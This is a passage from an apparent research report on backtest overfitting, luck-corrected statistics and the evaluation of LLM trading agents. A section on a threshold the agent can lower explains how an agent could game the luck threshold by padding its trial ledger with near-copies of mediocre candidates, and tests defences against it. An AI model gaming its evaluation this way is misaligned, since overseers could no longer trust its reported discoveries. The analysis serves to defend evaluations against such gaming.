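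Even an honest researcher may not know what counts as a test. Koshiyama and Firoozye (2019), in *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties*, ask whether looking at the data counts, and whether analysts should be penalized for one another's tests. They also doubt that anyone can design a strategy without knowing some financial history. A trial ledger records what one search tried but doesn't resolve these questions.

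### The winner's rank on the other half

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, offer a method that does not require an effective number of trials. Like the Reality Check, it needs the returns of every strategy. It tests whether choosing the past winner works better than choosing a strategy at random:

1. Put the returns in a table with one row per day and one column per strategy.
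2. Divide the rows into an even number of consecutive blocks of equal length, such as 16.
3. Take half of the blocks and find the strategy with the highest Sharpe ratio on them.
4. Rank that winner against all the other strategies on the remaining blocks.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every way of choosing half the blocks. With 16 blocks there are 12,870.

The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of splits in which the strategy that performs best on one half of the data ranks below the median on the other half. If results on one half don't predict results on the other, that strategy should rank above or below the median equally often, giving a probability of about 50%. If one strategy is clearly the best, the probability should be close to zero. Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting a strategy when the probability exceeds 5%.

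For the monthly rule on random prices, the method estimated a 55% probability of overfitting. A second search used prices with a real effect added, which raised returns in the first five days of each month. The best rule from that search had a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.54, not much above the earlier 1.27, but its probability of overfitting was only 13%. The method distinguished two backtests with similar Sharpe ratios, although both would have failed its 5% standard.

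More data lowers the probability of backtest overfitting considerably. In simulations with one good strategy (a yearly Sharpe ratio of 2) and 99 useless ones, the probability was between 10% and 20% with 1,000 days of data and at most 4% with 2,000. When the good strategy's ratio was only 1, the probability was between 70% and 80% with 1,000 days. It was this far above 50% partly because the researchers adjusted each strategy's returns to make its ratio over the full period exactly match its true value. A useless strategy that did well in one half of the data therefore had to do badly in the other.

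Using every block for both selection and testing avoids depending on one held-out period, which may be unusual. Bailey and colleagues calculate that 12,870 splits keep the estimation error below one percentage point, which would be true if the splits were independent. But the splits all reuse the same 16 blocks, and Koshiyama and Firoozye object that the resulting correlation affects the standard errors. They also point out that many splits do not preserve chronological order.

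A high probability of overfitting does not always mean that the winner is bad. If all the strategies are equally good, the winner's rank on the other half of the data is random and the probability is about 50%, but choosing the winner does no harm. The probability can also be low when every strategy loses money, if the same one consistently ranks first. The method therefore measures the reliability of the selection process, and deciding whether the winner is worth using requires a separate comparison with the benchmark or incumbent.

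The probability of backtest overfitting depends on how the selected strategy ranks against the others, so adding hopeless strategies to the search makes the winner look better. Adding them also usually raises the deflated Sharpe ratio's threshold, so reporting both measures makes this kind of manipulation harder.

When a search learns from earlier scores, Bailey and colleagues advise entering only its final result in the analysis. For a self-improving agent, each run would then count as a single trial, and the analyst would need many separate runs. Even so, if each run used the full history to guide its candidates, both halves of the data have already influenced the winner, and splitting it afterwards cannot undo that. Bailey and colleagues also warn against using the probability of overfitting to guide a search, because the search would then overfit to that measure too.

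### How backtested strategies performed later

The strongest test of a backtest is how well it predicts performance on later data. *All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki et al., 2016) applied this test to 888 trading algorithms written by users of Quantopian, an online platform for building and backtesting strategies. Each algorithm had at least six months of later data that its author could not have seen. The backtested Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. A machine learning model that combined many features of the backtests explained 17%.

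Noise in the later data explains some of this weak relationship. Over six months, an annualized Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1.4, so even a perfect measure of skill would have predicted such short records poorly. The study's more telling finding is that strategies users had backtested more times showed larger gaps between backtest and later performance. A general change in the market would not by itself produce this pattern, though users may have run more backtests on strategies that were fragile for other reasons.

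In *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2017), Antti Suhonen, Matthias Lennkh and Fabrice Perez studied 215 strategies that investment banks had developed and promoted. Alternative beta strategies follow fixed rules to capture known sources of return, such as the tendency of rising prices to keep rising. Sharpe ratios fell by a median of 73% from backtest to live trading, and the fall was over 30 percentage points greater for the most complex strategies than for the simplest. Overfitting would produce this pattern, because complex strategies have more settings to adjust.

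Luck in the search may not explain all of the 73%, because competitors may have copied some strategies and market conditions may have changed. The same caution applies to a comparison of specialised exchange-traded funds, which investors buy and sell like shares. According to CXO Advisory's *Financial Markets Flouters of Statistical Principles*, these funds beat the market by about 5% a year in backtests from before their launch and roughly matched it afterwards.

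Bailey and colleagues go further in their 2013 paper and argue that a good backtest predicts losses when nobody has controlled for overfitting. In their simulations, this happens if performance tends to return to a long-run level, because a lucky run is then followed by an unlucky one. Without that tendency, the selected strategies average a Sharpe ratio of 1.7 in the backtest and about zero afterwards. The bank products do not support a prediction of losses as a general rule, since a median fall of 73% still leaves about a quarter of the backtested ratio. Individual reversals are weak evidence for or against the claim. Sun and Lyuu (2022), in *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting*, found a rule with a ratio of 1.62 on the first 400 days of a random price series and about −1.02 on the next 400, although its expected profit on new data was exactly zero.

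## Return predictors and fund managers: estimating what share is luck

The Reality Check and the deflated Sharpe ratio test whether the best of many candidates did better than luck would explain. An agent that keeps a library of heuristics also needs to know what share of them are useless. As in the coin-toss example, that share depends on how many of the candidates the agent tried were useful and on how strict its test is.

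Suppose an agent tests 400 candidate heuristics, 40 of them useful. If a useful candidate has a 60% chance of passing and a useless one has a 5% chance, the agent will on average accept 24 useful heuristics and 18 useless ones. Useless heuristics then make up 43% of those accepted, even though only 5% of useless candidates pass.

| Useful candidates among 400 | Useful ones accepted | Useless ones accepted | False share | Upper limit from the count alone |
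|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.4 | 19.8 | 89% | 90% |
| 20 | 12 | 19 | 61% | 65% |
| 40 | 24 | 18 | 43% | 48% |
| 100 | 60 | 15 | 20% | 27% |
| 200 | 120 | 10 | 8% | 15% |

The agent does not know how many of its candidates are useful, but its trial ledger records how many it tried and how many passed. If all 400 were useless, about 20 would pass. When 42 pass, luck can therefore explain at most about 20 of them, or 48%. This limit is close to the true share when few candidates are useful, and too high when many are.

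### Are most published predictors false?

Finance researchers disagree about what share of return predictors are false. A return predictor is a company characteristic, such as earnings relative to share price, that is associated with higher or lower future returns on the company's shares. Researchers test one by simulating a portfolio, often called a factor, that buys the shares at one extreme of the characteristic and bets against those at the other. The portfolio's t-statistic is its average return divided by the standard error of that average. The usual hurdle is a t-statistic of about 2 in either direction, which a useless predictor clears 5% of the time.

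Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016), in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, argue that after so much data mining a new factor should have a t-statistic above 3, and that "most claimed research findings in financial economics are likely false". In the example with 40 useful candidates, raising the hurdle from 2 to 3 would cut the number of useless candidates accepted from 18 to about 1. It would also cut the number of useful candidates accepted from 24 to about 9, if all the useful candidates are equally good.

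Chen (2021), in *Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true*, reaches the opposite conclusion using the same kind of limit as in the table. Journals rarely publish failures, so nobody knows how many predictors researchers tried. Chen instead uses a mechanical search through company accounts, which produced 29,000 strategies with no theory behind them. A third of these had a t-statistic beyond 2. If researchers with theories succeed at least that often, at most 15% of their findings are false (5% divided by 33%).

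Chen then tightens the limit by counting the weakest results. A useless strategy has a t-statistic between −0.5 and 0.5 about 38.3% of the time, but only 21.5% of the 29,000 strategies fell in that range. So at most 21.5/38.3, or 56%, of all the strategies could be useless, even if every one in that range was. This lowers the limit on the false share from 15% to 9%.

These figures come from portfolios that give small and large companies equal weight. When portfolios weight companies by market value, fewer strategies succeed, and the limit rises to between 20% and 41%, depending on the risk adjustment. Most findings would still be true, but the majority would be much smaller.

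The weakest step is applying the result of the mechanical search to published research, since researchers may have tried many variants of bad ideas. Chen therefore also extrapolates from published t-statistics, assuming that weaker results are more common among those left unpublished. This method gives limits between 10% and 32% on the share due to luck when applied to five earlier surveys of the literature.

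Harvey and colleagues' own estimates imply a similar share. When Chen simulated their preferred model, only 9% of the factors with a t-statistic above 2 had a true return of zero. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what "false" means. Harvey and colleagues counted 296 published significant factors and described 158 of them, or 53%, as false discoveries because they failed Bonferroni's correction. With a more lenient correction, the count fell to 80, or 27%.

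Chen objects that a factor can fail a strict test and still be real. In the simulation, Bonferroni's correction requires a t-statistic of 3.8, and some factors with true returns of 0.75% a month or more miss it. The objection seems right. In the earlier example where a heuristic needed 18 successes in 20 tries, more than 96% of good heuristics would fail, and calling them false would be wrong. A strict test can still be a sensible rule for promotion, but the number of candidates that fail it is not a measure of how many are useless.

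Researchers also cannot determine from the published record where the hurdle should be. *Do t-Statistic Hurdles Need to be Raised?* (2022) gives an example in which 50 of 1,000 useless factors pass by luck. If 1,000 factors pass in total, those 50 are only 5% of the discoveries, and the usual hurdle is high enough. Researchers who see only the published factors cannot easily tell whether this is the case, but an agent with a complete trial ledger can.

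### Why returns fall after a discovery

Returns on later data provide evidence that does not depend on unpublished failures. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) tracked 97 predictors after the original samples ended. Returns were 26% lower out of sample and 58% lower after publication. They treat the 26% as an upper limit on the effect of data mining and attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to investors trading on the published research. Consistent with this explanation, returns were higher in volatile, thinly traded shares, which are costly to trade.

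Returns could fall by 26% even if every predictor were real, with luck accounting for about a quarter of each one's original return. The fall therefore does not mean that 26% of the predictors were false. If most of them were worthless, the fall would be much larger.

Shrinkage, Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse, predicts a fall of this kind. It moves each measured result towards the group average, and moves unreliable results further. Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, show that this is equivalent to adding some average results to each record. For heuristics that succeed about half the time and whose true success rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, this means adding 100 tries at the group's average success rate.

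The correction requires an estimate of how much true quality varies. The empirical Bayes method estimates this variation by comparing the spread of the candidates' measured results with the spread that chance alone would produce. Chen and Zimmermann (2018), in *Publication Bias and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, found that returns varied more across 156 published predictors than noise could explain. They therefore estimated that publication bias had inflated the returns only slightly, and that the corrected figures were 12% lower, less than half of McLean and Pontiff's upper limit.

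An agent would need fairly long records to use this method. If 100 heuristics have 20 tries each, chance alone gives their success rates a standard deviation of 11.2 points. Real differences with a standard deviation of 5 points would raise that to 12.2. The agent could hardly distinguish the two cases, because its estimate of the standard deviation would have a standard error of about 0.9 points. With 200 tries each, the two figures would be 3.5 and 6.1 points, and the difference would be obvious.

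### Learning from similar candidates

Jensen and colleagues extend shrinkage by sorting 153 factors into 13 themes, such as momentum (the tendency of rising prices to keep rising). Their hierarchical Bayesian model assumes that factors in the same theme have partly similar returns, so it moves each factor's estimate towards its theme's average as well as towards zero. A strong result is more believable in a successful theme than in one where most factors fail, where it is probably luck.

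Suppose an agent's heuristics fall into families, and true success rates within each family have a standard deviation of 5 points. A heuristic that succeeds in 16 of 20 tries has a measured rate of 80%. If its family averages 60%, its estimated true rate is about 63%, but if its family averages 45%, the estimate is only 51%. This calculation assumes that each family is large and that its members' errors are independent. If the agent scored them all on the same tasks, luck could also inflate the family average, and Jensen and colleagues' formula would shrink that average too.

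Their main result is a replication rate, the share of factors with a statistically significant positive return. They start from the rate of only 35% that Hou, Xue and Zhang reported, and change one thing at a time.

| Change | Replication rate |
|---|---|
| Hou, Xue and Zhang's result | 35% |
| Longer data, 15 more factors and different portfolio construction | 55.6% |
| Leave out factors that the original studies did not find significant | 61.3% |
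| Subtract the return due to market exposure | 82.4% |
| Apply a standard correction for multiple testing | 75.6% |
| Use the hierarchical model instead of that correction | 82.4% |

The whole rise from 35% to 82.4% comes before any correction for multiple testing, and the largest steps come from choices about data and measurement. Subtracting the return due to market exposure makes sense for testing whether a factor earns more than its risk justifies. Low-risk shares, for example, can have a real advantage that does not show in their raw returns. But testing this is different from testing whether the factor made money, which is part of why the two studies disagree.

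Jensen and colleagues' model puts the false share among its discoveries at 0.1%, far below even Chen's lowest estimate of 9%, partly because Chen's figure is an upper limit. They also define a false discovery differently. They assume that true returns follow a normal curve around zero, so almost no factor has a true return of exactly zero, and they count any factor with a positive true return as a true discovery, however small the return. If every heuristic an agent keeps uses resources, for instance by lengthening its prompts, very small gains would be better counted as failures.

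Publication bias could also distort the model, because the model uses published factors to estimate how much to shrink. Under more cautious assumptions that allow for this bias, the replication rate fell only to between 79.8% and 81.5%. Kelly and Pedersen also work for AQR, an investment firm that may or may not use similar techniques, according to the paper's disclosure.

Jensen and colleagues' best evidence against a high hurdle comes from factors that passed under the hierarchical model but failed the standard multiple-testing correction. Each year from 1990 to 2020, they selected these factors using only the data available at the time, and counted only returns from after each factor's original study period. As a group, the factors earned 0.93 units of market-adjusted return per unit of risk in the United States, with a t-statistic above 5.

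Jensen and colleagues simulated 130 factors to compare the standard correction with the hierarchical model. Both kept the share of false discoveries low when few factors worked, but the hierarchical model found many more of the working factors when there were more of them. The simulation favoured the hierarchical model because they generated the data from its assumptions and gave it the true spreads.

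A real predictor may still be useless to an investor. Chen cites research showing that published strategies have not been profitable in recent years after trading costs.

### How many fund managers are skilled

The same question arises for fund managers. Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010), in *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, studied 2,076 American share funds with at least five years of monthly returns between 1975 and 2006. They measured each fund's alpha, the part of its return after fees that is not explained by its exposure to the market and three well-known strategies. A fund is skilled if its true alpha is positive, unskilled if it is negative, and zero-alpha if the manager's skill just covers the costs.

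They estimated the size of each group without having to decide which funds belonged to it:

1. For each fund, calculate the p-value for the hypothesis that its true alpha is zero. Zero-alpha funds have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those of skilled and unskilled funds should be close to 0.
2. Count the p-values above a threshold such as 0.6, which should nearly all belong to zero-alpha funds. If 30% of funds are in this top 40% of the range, zero-alpha funds make up about 30/0.4, or 75%, of the total.
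3. Choose a significance level, such as 20%. Half of that, or 10%, of the zero-alpha funds should look skilled by luck. Subtract them from all the funds that look skilled, and do the same for those that look unskilled.

In the real data, 170 funds, or 8.2%, looked skilled at the 20% significance level. Luck accounted for 7.6 percentage points, so more than nine in ten of these apparent winners were lucky. The remaining 0.6%, about 12 funds, was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Barras and colleagues classed 75.4% of funds as zero-alpha and 24.0% as unskilled. Before fees and other expenses, 9.6% of funds had a positive alpha, so most of the successful managers' gains went to the fund companies rather than to investors.

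The estimates can also help investors choose funds. For each year from 1980, Barras and colleagues selected the funds with the best records, and set a stricter threshold when they estimated that more of the apparent winners were lucky. The resulting portfolio had an alpha of 1.45% a year and did better than always buying the top tenth of funds. An agent could likewise raise its standard for promoting heuristics whenever it estimates that a larger share of the apparently successful ones are false.

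Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou (2019), in *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, object that the method treats weak evidence of skill as a lack of skill. The second step works only if skilled and unskilled funds rarely have high p-values. But with a typical fund's 180 or so months of data, a true alpha of 2% a year is only about one standard error from zero, so the fund's p-value will be above 0.5 about a third of the time. With a threshold of 0.5, the method doubles that share and classes about 65% of these funds as zero-alpha, or 90% if the true alpha is 1%.

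In one simulation, only 6.25% of funds had a true alpha of zero, and the rest were 1% above or below it. The method classified 80% of the funds as zero-alpha and found almost no skilled funds, although 7.5% were skilled. Adding more funds does not reduce this bias, because each fund's record stays just as noisy. Longer records help, but with alphas this small, even 200 years of data were not enough.

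Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou also point out an inconsistency in the original results. If 75% of funds have zero alpha after expenses that average 1% a year, at least 75% must have a positive alpha before expenses. The method found only about 10%, which is strong evidence that it missed many funds with small alphas.

Barras, Scaillet and Wermers replied in *Reassessing false discoveries in mutual fund performance* (2020), where they reproduced the critics' results but disputed some of their simulation settings. With data up to 2018, they calculated that the method would misclassify 32% of funds with an alpha of 2%, compared with the critics' 65%. Halving the error through longer records alone would take about 39 years of data per fund. Twelve more years of data cannot provide that, so the different settings must explain part of the improvement. Barras and his colleagues agree that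 anyone using the method should first check how it performs on similar data, especially when samples are small. Maryland Smith's *Taking Another Look At A Way to Evaluate Mutual Funds* (2020) quotes their defence that the method is "simple and fast".

Other researchers have looked for ways to miss fewer skilled managers. Harvey and Liu (2020) found that current methods lack the power to detect managers who outperform, and proposed setting the hurdle according to what ratio of missed to false discoveries is acceptable. *Mutual Funds Conditional Performance Free of Data Snooping Bias* adds information about each fund's characteristics, which helped identify more of the skilled funds in simulations like those used by both sides of the dispute.

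The critics' calculation also applies to an agent's heuristics. If a heuristic raises the true success rate from 50% to 55%, that gain is less than half the standard error after 20 tries. With a threshold of 0.5, the p-value method would then count about 92% of such heuristics as useless. It would still count about 42% as useless after 200 tries, and about 1% after 1,000.

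## Language models that search for trading strategies

Finance's corrections for luck depend on knowing how many strategies someone tried. When a language model searches for strategies, the software around it can record every attempt, but researchers rarely use such a record. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of trading with language models and found none that corrected its results for the number of configurations tried. FinMem's developers chose their trading agent's risk setting by picking the one with the highest return in the test period itself.

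### A search that counts its own trials

Gençay (2026) built a system that keeps a trial ledger automatically, described in *What survives honest evaluation?*. The agent assembles strategies from approved features, such as a share's momentum over a chosen number of days, and never writes code. The software checks each step and returns an error if, for example, the agent names a feature that does not exist. Without these checks, all 60 of a model's proposals were invalid, but with them 99 of 100 were valid. Every valid strategy goes through the same backtesting program, which enters it in the ledger, so the agent cannot run an unrecorded test.

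In the main experiment, GPT-4.1 searched for strategies on 453 large American shares using data from 2017 to 2021. Gençay held out the years 2022 to 2025 for testing. After 102 trials, the best strategy had a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding all the shares equally. Given the number of trials and the spread of their results, luck alone would give the best one a ratio of about 1.21. The deflated Sharpe ratio was 0.86, below the 0.95 that Gençay required. In the held-out years, the strategy's Sharpe ratio was 0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.80 to 1.14. It returned 4.7%, compared with 40.8% for holding the shares.

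A more ordinary test would have accepted this strategy. Its ratio of 1.69 over five years is about 3.8 standard errors above zero, and the p-value is about 0.8% even after a Bonferroni correction for 102 trials. A critic model used the results of earlier strategies to steer the next proposal, so adaptive reuse may have raised the score in a way that neither correction accounts for. The strategy may also have had a real edge that faded. The probability of backtest overfitting was only 1%, because the winner kept its high rank among candidates that mostly lost money.

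Gençay also ran five shorter searches of 18 trials each. All five found the same kind of strategy, which trades on sudden rises in volatility. The five winning strategies made money in the held-out years, with Sharpe ratios between 0.59 and 0.70, but none passed. Their deflated ratios were between 0.15 and 0.29, and any value below 0.5 means that the winner scored below the luck threshold. This suggests that some truly bad candidates raised the threshold. The five searches are also not five separate confirmations, since three produced nearly identical strategies.

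With a different model, Claude Sonnet 5, the best of 100 candidate strategies had a ratio of 0.44 in the search period and −0.33 afterwards.

Some investments did meet this study's standard for certifying a strategy, which is that the interval for the held-out Sharpe ratio excludes zero. In a test on 39 exchange-traded funds, with 2017 to 2025 held out, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 had a ratio of 0.85 (interval 0.24 to 1.53), and an equal mix of all 39 funds had 0.71 (0.07 to 1.46). The Sharpe ratio of the agent's best strategy on the same funds fell from 0.37 to −0.23 in the held-out period. A portfolio with random weights made 23% over the nine years, so a profit on held-out data is weak evidence by itself that a strategy works.

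A longer test helped the benchmarks that passed. Over the four held-out years used for American shares, the S&P 500 fund's ratio was 0.67, only about 1.3 standard errors above zero, so the fund would probably have failed on those years alone.

The number of trials counted also has to match the search that produced the strategy. Holding all the shares equally scores 0.99 when judged alone, but 0.45 when treated as one of the 102 trials. Gençay considers the first figure the right one, because nobody chose this benchmark for its results. Gençay's own rules for trading gold also counted as a single trial in the study. They made 34% from 2007 to 2016, then lost 13% from 2017 to 2025 while gold gained 257%. Counting them as one trial was probably generous, since traders usually try several versions of a system before settling on one.

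### Leaks that deflation cannot detect

To test whether deflation catches leaked information, Gençay planted a strategy that used the next day's returns. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 in the search period and 51.5 in the held-out years, and its deflated ratio was 1.00. Deflation did not catch the leak because it corrects for luck, and the strategy's results came from the leaked returns. The held-out years did not expose the leak either, because the strategy used the next day's returns there too. The system guards against such leaks by limiting strategies to a menu of approved features, none of which use future data.

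A ratio of 35 would look suspicious, but real leaks can produce results that look like ordinary good ones. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested a simple rule that buys a share for a day after a good earnings headline and bets against it after a bad one. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when the backtest matched headlines to prices by date, but lost 0.07% per trade when it could use each headline only after publication. Companies had released 178 of the headlines after the market closed, so the first backtest traded on news that had not yet been published. A ledger would have recorded that backtest as a normal trial with a good score.

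### A threshold that the agent can lower

Gençay's first system corrected the winner's score after the search ended. The system in *Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026) instead recalculates the luck threshold after every trial, as √V × K(N) for the trials so far. A candidate becomes the incumbent only if its score exceeds both the best score so far and this threshold. When the search ends, the program checks the winner against the final threshold and reports no discovery if the winner fails.

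One would expect each extra trial to raise the bar, since it gives luck another chance. But a mediocre trial lowers it, an effect that Gençay calls variance dilution:

1. Suppose the ledger has N trials. Their variance V is the sum of the squared distances from the average, divided by N − 1.
2. Add a trial whose score is exactly average. The sum stays the same but the divisor becomes N, so √V falls by a fraction of about 1/(2N).
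3. K(N) grows roughly like √(2 ln N), so the extra trial raises it by a fraction of only about 1/(2N ln N).
4. The bar therefore changes by a fraction of about −(1 − 1/ln N)/(2N), which is negative from the third trial on.

With 100 trials in the ledger, adding an average candidate cuts the spread, √V, by 0.5% and raises K(N) by about 0.1%, so the bar falls. If the new candidate's score is d standard deviations from the average, √V changes by a fraction of about (d² − 1)/(2N), so any candidate within about 0.9 standard deviations lowers the bar. An agent could therefore get its favourite strategy to pass by padding the ledger with near-copies of mediocre ones.

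Gençay proposes two defences. The first is a variance floor, which stops the program from using a value of V below 0.12, a figure taken from earlier searches. The second is a bar that can rise but not fall. Gençay tested both by replaying 12 recorded searches with 30 near-average copies inserted after the thirtieth trial. The table compares those results with a worked example in which the first 30 Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 0.4 and the next 30 are all average.

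| Type of bar | Example: after 30 trials | Example: after 30 average ones more | Median change in the replays | Replays that accepted a strategy after the padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.83 | 0.66 | −0.18 | 4 of 12 |
| With variance floor | 0.83 | 0.81 | −0.05 | 1 of 12 |
| Never falls | 0.83 | 0.83 | no fall | 1 of 12 |

A smaller problem remains. Extreme results would raise the bar permanently, so an agent that already has a good candidate has a reason to avoid bold experiments.

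One could also calculate the spread from the length of the data, as Harvey and Liu do. Five years of data give a spread of 0.45, regardless of the other candidates' scores, so padding could only raise the threshold. Gençay's floor corresponds to a lower spread of 0.35.

There is little evidence that the models learned to exploit dilution. The median share of near-copies was 69% when the critic could see the plain bar, 65% when it could not, and 64% with a bar that never falls. Deliberate padding would produce this pattern, but each figure comes from three runs, and the difference between 69% and 65% nearly disappears under other definitions of a near-copy.

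### What 53 searches found

Gençay ran 53 searches with a budget of 100 candidates each, using GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5. Of the 37 that used the bar, 36 reported no discovery. All 16 without it reported a strategy, because a search without a bar always reports its best candidate. In all 53 searches, the interval for the selected strategy's held-out Sharpe ratio included zero. For searches that reported no discovery, this check used the strategy they would otherwise have selected. The one strategy that passed the bar had a held-out Sharpe ratio of 0.58, with an interval from −0.29 to 1.54.

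The bar was stricter in practice than its formula suggests. If all the candidates were useless and independent, the best one would beat the expected best score in about 43% of searches, so about 16 of the 37 would be expected to pass by luck. Overlap between candidates probably explains part of the shortfall, and candidates that were worse than useless may explain more of it.

The rule is looser than the earlier study's in another respect, because a candidate only has to exceed the threshold, which is equivalent to a deflated ratio above 0.5 instead of 0.95. The earlier study's winner had a ratio of 1.69 against a threshold of 1.21, so it would have passed, even though its ratio was 0.18 afterwards.

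The agent can also use the bar to decide when to stop. Three of the searches ended after eight or nine trials, once the bar had matched or exceeded the best score for three trials in a row. They cost about $0.10 each, compared with $1.80 for a full search. Stopping early saves money when there is no good strategy to find, but the agent misses any good strategy it would have tried later.

### How many trials were independent

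Every trial counts equally toward the bar, although more than 60% of GPT-4.1's candidates were near-copies of earlier ones. Gençay reports three measures of the variety in about 100 trials, and their results differ. The Kish size, a formula from survey sampling, is N/(1 + (N − 1)r), where N is the number of trials and r is the average correlation between the candidates' returns. The effective rank estimates how many independent patterns make up those returns. The third measure is the number of distinct hypotheses.

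The table shows what each would mean for the 102-trial search, keeping its spread of results unchanged.

| Way of counting | Number of trials | Luck threshold | Deflated ratio of the 1.69 strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every trial | 102 | 1.21 | 0.86 |
| Distinct hypotheses | 22 to 44 | 0.93 to 1.06 | 0.96 to 0.92 |
| Kish size | 10 to 32 | 0.75 to 1.00 | 0.98 to 0.94 |
| Effective rank | 6 to 8 | 0.62 to 0.70 | 0.99 |

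Whether the strategy passes at 0.95 therefore depends on how many trials are counted. That search contained 22 distinct combinations of features, and counting only those would give a deflated ratio of about 0.96. But, as with clusters of trials, 22 is too low if the agent picks the best single version. The right number lies between 22 and 102, so the strategy was closer to the threshold than 0.86 suggests.

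The Kish size seems the least suitable of the three. A value of 25 for about 100 trials implies an average correlation of only 0.03, which is hard to reconcile with so many near-copies unless positive and negative correlations cancelled out. In the searches with a bar, Claude Sonnet 5 also had a smaller Kish size than GPT-4.1 (20 against 25), even though it tried more distinct hypotheses (44 against 26).

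Gençay uses the full count during the search because an agent could manipulate the alternatives. Near-copies raise the average correlation and so reduce the Kish size, which would lower the threshold even faster than dilution alone.

### What a failed test leaves open

A strategy that fails these tests may still be good. The next table gives the approximate chance that a strategy with a real edge would pass each test. The last column uses the threshold of 1.21 from the 102-trial search.

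| True yearly Sharpe ratio | Interval excludes zero after 4 held-out years | Interval excludes zero after 9 held-out years | Exceeds a bar of 1.21 over 5 search years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 14% | 2% |
| 0.6 | 22% | 44% | 9% |
| 1.0 | 52% | 85% | 32% |
| 1.5 | 85% | 99% | 74% |

A strategy as good as the stock market, with a true ratio of about 0.6, would usually fail all three. Gençay calculates that such a strategy needs about 11 years of data to reach a t-statistic of 2. Even then, it would have only about an even chance of passing, and an 80% chance would take about 22 years.

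Without the bar, the searches that used company accounts selected strategies with held-out ratios of up to 0.77, about 1.5 standard errors above zero. None of three searches with the bar reported a discovery. The selected strategies could be lucky or good, and four years of data are not enough to tell which. Gençay acknowledges that the study included no strategy with a known real edge, so it did not measure how often the bar rejects good ones. An agent that tests heuristics on tasks can reduce this uncertainty more easily than an investor can, because it can usually run more tasks.

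### What the models already knew

Held-out years are a fair test only if the model's training data does not cover them. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1* page lists a knowledge cutoff of June 2024, and Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5* page lists January 2026. GPT-4.1's training data may therefore cover 29 of the 48 held-out months from 2022 to 2025, and Claude Sonnet 5's may cover all of them. The approved features keep future prices out of the backtest, but they cannot remove what a model learned in training about which kinds of strategy did well.

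Such knowledge can be detailed. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves, and it got the direction right 75% of the time. For periods after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, with an interval that included zero.

Memory of the held-out years would raise the strategies' scores, so it cannot explain why they failed, though it would cast doubt on any strategy that passed. The models' training data also covers the search period, which makes the count of trials less reliable. A model trained on text about which strategies worked from 2017 to 2021 can propose a good one on its first attempt, and the ledger will record it as a single trial.

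Other researchers have tested for memorization by comparing results before and after a model's training cutoff. *Profit Mirage* (2025) ran five published trading agents on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. All five did much worse in the second half of 2024 than in the middle of 2021, although market conditions were similar. Xu and colleagues caution that such a drop alone cannot prove memorization, because no two market periods are the same.

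Hiding company names does not reliably prevent recall. Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, removed names, people and dates from news about S&P 500 companies and asked commercial models to pick the right company from four candidates. The models chose correctly in 62% to 74% of cases, compared with 28% for a method that used only how much news each company usually gets.

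### Published strategies on new data

*Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) retested two published agents, FinMem and FinAgent. FinMem's developers had reported a Sharpe ratio of 2.68 on Tesla shares over six months. Li and colleagues reran it on the same shares and dates and got 0.93 with one model and 0.40 with another. Market luck cannot explain the difference, since the prices were the same. Li and colleagues used their own cost assumptions, and a language model's answers also vary between runs. In Wang's experiments, two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average.

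Li and colleagues then tested both agents, FinAgent and FinMem, on data from 2004 to 2024. Earlier studies had often used a few famous companies, such as Tesla and Amazon, that investors already knew to be winners. The new test chose from the companies in the S&P 500 at each date, including some that later left the market. When shares were chosen at random, holding them gave an average Sharpe ratio of 0.32, compared with 0.09 for FinAgent and −0.25 for FinMem. Both agents did significantly worse than holding the shares under each of the three selection methods with a reported significance test. They did so even though their models' training data probably covered much of the period, which should have helped them.

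Li and colleagues conclude that the agents lack real skill, since neither agent had a significant alpha (p-values above 0.34), but that conclusion is too strong for one case. On shares with strong momentum, FinAgent's estimated alpha was 6.6% a year, but the estimate was too imprecise to show skill or rule it out. The agents' shortfall against simply holding the shares is better evidence that they lack skill.

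Dehkordi and colleagues kept a ledger of their trials and sealed some of their data until they had fixed their analysis. Their fine-tuned model predicted share price moves from company news. The average daily rank correlation between its predictions and the actual moves fell from 0.065 in the last validation quarter to 0.020 on the sealed 2026 data. The ledger held 545 trials at that point, and the highest deflated Sharpe ratio of any strategy, after costs, was 0.024.

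After opening the sealed data, the researchers tested whether predictions about trading after the market opened were more reliable under particular conditions. Of 75 combinations of model and condition, eight did well enough in both validation quarters to pass a strict rule. Strategies based on these eight had Sharpe ratios of up to 6.8 in the validation data. On the 2026 data, five of the eight effects changed sign, and every strategy lost money after costs.

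Some of the original signal was probably real. On days when companies reported earnings, the fine-tuned model's correlation was 0.125 and 0.106 in the two validation quarters and 0.134 in 2026. The researchers noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, so it needs a new test. The signal would also be hard to trade on, because most of the price move predicted from the news had happened by the time the market opened.

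## A statistical test before each prompt change: PACE

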